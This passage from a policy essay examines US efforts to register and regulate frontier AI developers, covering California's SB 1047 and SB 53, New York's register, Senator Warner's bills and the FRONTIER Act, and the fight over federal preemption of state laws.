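Some of the order's ideas survived under Trump. By 2026 his Commerce Department required some chip exporters to vet their customers and had written rules on remote access to chips. Those rules were mostly meant to keep technology from China, which suggests that his administration objected more to keeping records on American companies than to record-keeping in general.

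### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have gone well beyond reporting. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and send the state attorney general regular statements of compliance. The attorney general could have sued over serious harm. Operators of large clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records on them and be able to cut them off.

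OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Open-source developers feared being held responsible for what other people did with their models. Wiener made concessions in August 2024, such as dropping a proposed new agency. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but most of the other opponents did not change their position.

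The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He thought it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA. In his veto message, he also objected that a threshold based on size could miss small but dangerous models. That objection probably was not decisive, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

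In between, Newsom had asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed an approach that Ziosi (2026) sums up in *Trust but Verify* as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them.

SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits, the checks on cloud customers and the special liability for harm. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million, whereas New York can fine developers $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act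 Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

Many of the people who had fought over SB 1047 could accept transparency rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* proposed transparency and whistleblower rules as common ground for people who had "disagreed bitterly" about the earlier bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted Congress to set the rules. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law, a plan it called "reverse federalism".

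The agreement left SB 53 with weak requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply by announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk. It could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. The largest developers were already publishing safety policies, so SB 53 required little new from them.

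The Carnegie Endowment found that bills in New York and Michigan had also moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were returning with narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones.

### How open-source developers won an exemption

Open-source developers won a clearer victory in California over a law unrelated to training models. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age when the user sets up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but a volunteer-maintained version of Linux may have no user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code to a system.

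Open-source organisations, developers and users complained that small projects might have to stop serving Californians. Legislators then exempted from the law anyone who distributes software under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it, and Colorado took a similar approach. Slater thinks the developers succeeded because they could explain exactly where the law did not fit the way they worked. He also warns that this requires lawyers and engineers with time to follow legislation, and volunteer projects often lack them.

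The same method could work against a badly drafted AI register. But an exemption based on licence terms would be harder to win, because it would cover a billion-dollar company's open-weight model as well as a hobbyist's. An unregistered model that might help someone build a weapon is also more frightening than an operating system without an age check.

### New York creates a register

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, with much the same scope and many of the same definitions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks their drafters probably coordinated. It says California's law covers transparency, New York's adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois's adds outside audits. Only New York's law clearly creates a register. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, but not to register.

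New York will require large frontier developers to file disclosures from 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did in the past five years. It must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the details change. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

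New York's registration requirement came in amendments that otherwise mostly suited the industry. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original RAISE Act too vague and signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also added the registration requirement, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) noted when Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. Developers had little reason to fight this requirement because the amendments spared them a second, conflicting set of safety rules.

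Free-market groups disagree about these laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The R Street Institute put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of the state policies it most dislikes. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* warned that the audits in Illinois's bill would be inconsistent or even meaningless without an agreed way to evaluate models. It also quoted the bill's lead sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, saying that "the states shouldn't be doing this".

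### Voluntary tests and Senator Warner's register

In early June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Companies can decline, so opponents of mandatory rules had little to object to. The order remains the administration's main policy on testing before release.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July as part of a package that was also prominent in his re-election campaign, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a copy of any frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and to enter the model in a registry run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

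The registration duty in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is weak. The bill sets a fine of at least $100,000 a day for withholding a model from the NSA but no fine for failing to register, although the attorney general could still try to enforce the duty in court. Developers could also contest whether a model belonged on the registry.

The definition of a frontier model would worry small developers more. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, and covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone "could" modify to do so. An open-weight model from a start-up might qualify if another person could later train it to write malware. Fifty days of fines at the minimum rate would equal the whole annual budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year, but about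 0.1 per cent of the budget of a laboratory that spends $5 billion.

The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the bill as a mandatory checkpoint without a licence, since the NSA could not refuse permission to release a model. But the fine for a company that withholds a model continues until the company obtains security guidance from the NSA, and the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue that guidance. Delay by the NSA could therefore keep a model off the market for some time after its developer had broken the rule. The bill also does not specify what happens if testing takes more than 21 days or who settles disputes about the results.

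Thom Tillis, a Republican, co-sponsored the 2024 predecessor to Warner's bill, but Warner introduced the 2026 bill alone. It has made little progress, so opponents have not needed to campaign against it. King & Spalding thought it was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

### A register of data centres by another name

Warner's package includes a second bill that might reveal more about where compute is. The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would make any data centre that needs at least 25 megawatts report its water and electricity use, its backup power and some details of its site. Federal agencies would publish the reports every year. A company that knowingly failed to report could be fined up to $100,000 a day.

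A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws slightly more than 25 megawatts, so the bill would cover sites with a fifth of the computing power that Biden's order set as its threshold for clusters. The resulting list would also include data centres that do no AI work, and it would not show how many chips each site has or which customers rent them. Still, it would give officials a good starting point for finding places that could run a dangerous model on a large scale.

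This bill would also differ politically from a chip register because it offers most voters something they would notice, an explanation for their electricity bills. People protesting against data centres would have a reason to support it, even if they had never heard of compute governance. Opponents could still call it a register, but they would struggle to present a 25-megawatt building as a private tool of thought.

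### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required transparency and twice-yearly audits from the largest developers, and barred states for three years from regulating AI development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois.

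House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed it. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

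On 23 July the sponsors, joined by four more members from both parties, introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act. It would create the first federal register of AI developers, and its wording follows New York's closely. A developer would have to register if, over the past three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a fine of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's, and requires developers to renew their registration every year. The Commerce Department would publish the list of developers but could not refuse a filing.

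The bill addresses the fear that a register will expand. Officials could raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but they could not lower them without a new law. Yet within days *Congress moves at tech pace*, a largely favourable analysis from the Canary Institute, urged the sponsors to let officials lower the computing threshold and to extend the register to smaller developers. The sponsors have not accepted either suggestion, but anyone who expects supporters of a narrow register to ask for a wider one could cite the analysis as an example.

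The FRONTIER Act is also stricter than a register because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, for 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. Companies might find that power much more alarming than an annual form. They could still support the bill because it would replace the three state laws, including New York's register.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models after the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The act, like Warner's bills, will lapse when this Congress ends on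 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Opposing a register and opposing federal control

More than 100 organisations signed a letter against the Great American AI Act. *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, from the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, reproduces the letter. The signatories included large unions, the digital-rights group Access Now, musicians' associations, campaigners against child exploitation, and the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Such a varied group might look like a clear example of a coalition against AI record-keeping.

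The signers thought that transparency from the largest developers was "worth doing", but they objected to taking power from the states. They argued that rules about developing a model could not be kept separate from rules about deploying it, because the main way to stop a model from giving dangerous answers is to train it differently. AI companies could therefore challenge almost any state safety law as a rule about development, and a state with a small budget might give up before a court ruled.

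Some conservatives agree with them. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a study for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) disputes the administration's claim that state laws form a confusing patchwork. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

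Many critics of AI registration take the opposite side on this question. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses within their borders. Investors might tolerate a federal register that replaced state laws but reject one that left them alone, and unions might do the reverse.

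Suppose 40 senators want a federal register but would never vote to override state law, 35 would accept a register only if it did override state law, and 25 want no register at all. A bill with only a register gets 40 votes, and a bill that adds the override gets 35. Both fall well short of 60, so the 25 opponents would win without persuading anyone, even though 75 senators would accept a register in some form.

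John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, was working with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a stricter bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have, and they had published no text by mid-September. Cruz's willingness to discuss blocking models marked a shift in the debate, since he had led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI in 2025.

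### What a Democratic Congress could change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. They will choose committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing, so Warner's proposals should at least get more attention. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that lapses, but they can use the same text.

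A bill to create a register will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it. His administration prefers voluntary testing and wants federal law to override state laws, which many Democrats oppose. The obvious bargain is a mandatory register in exchange for limits on state law, but House Democrats have already rejected one version of that. If a serious accident made them impatient, they could accept narrower limits, perhaps covering only the duties that the federal law itself imposes. Otherwise, a Democratic majority may find it easier to protect New York's register than to create a national one.

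### The conditions applied to model rules

The table applies the six conditions for blocking a register to four decisions and two pending bills. SB 1047 and SB 53 did not propose registers, but their opponents contested similar duties.

| Condition | SB 1047, 2024 | Order 14110, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 | New York register, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Secure AI Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
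| Opponents defend the status quo | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many ordinary people expect to register | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| No exemption has split the opponents | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Workability is in doubt | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| No recent event makes inaction costly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stands alone or relies on reluctant implementers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
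| Result | Vetoed | Revoked | Passed | Passed | Pending | Pending |

"Exemption" here includes other concessions, such as dropping audits or replacing conflicting state rules. Five of the six conditions favoured SB 1047's opponents, while three favoured SB 53's and two favoured New York's. The conditions explain what happened to Biden's order less well, because a change of president mattered more than any of them.

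The second row is "No" throughout. Ordinary people never expected to file anything under these measures, so the disputes involved companies, researchers and advocacy groups, and officials could settle most of them by changing the text. Disputes over gun registration were much harder to settle this way.

Only two of the six conditions favour the FRONTIER Act's opponents, so the bill ought to have a good chance. If it lapses in January, the most likely reason is the dispute over state law, which the six conditions don't cover. Its sponsors could remove that obstacle by letting the states keep their laws, but they might then lose the companies and Republicans who were willing to accept a register if the bill overrode those laws.
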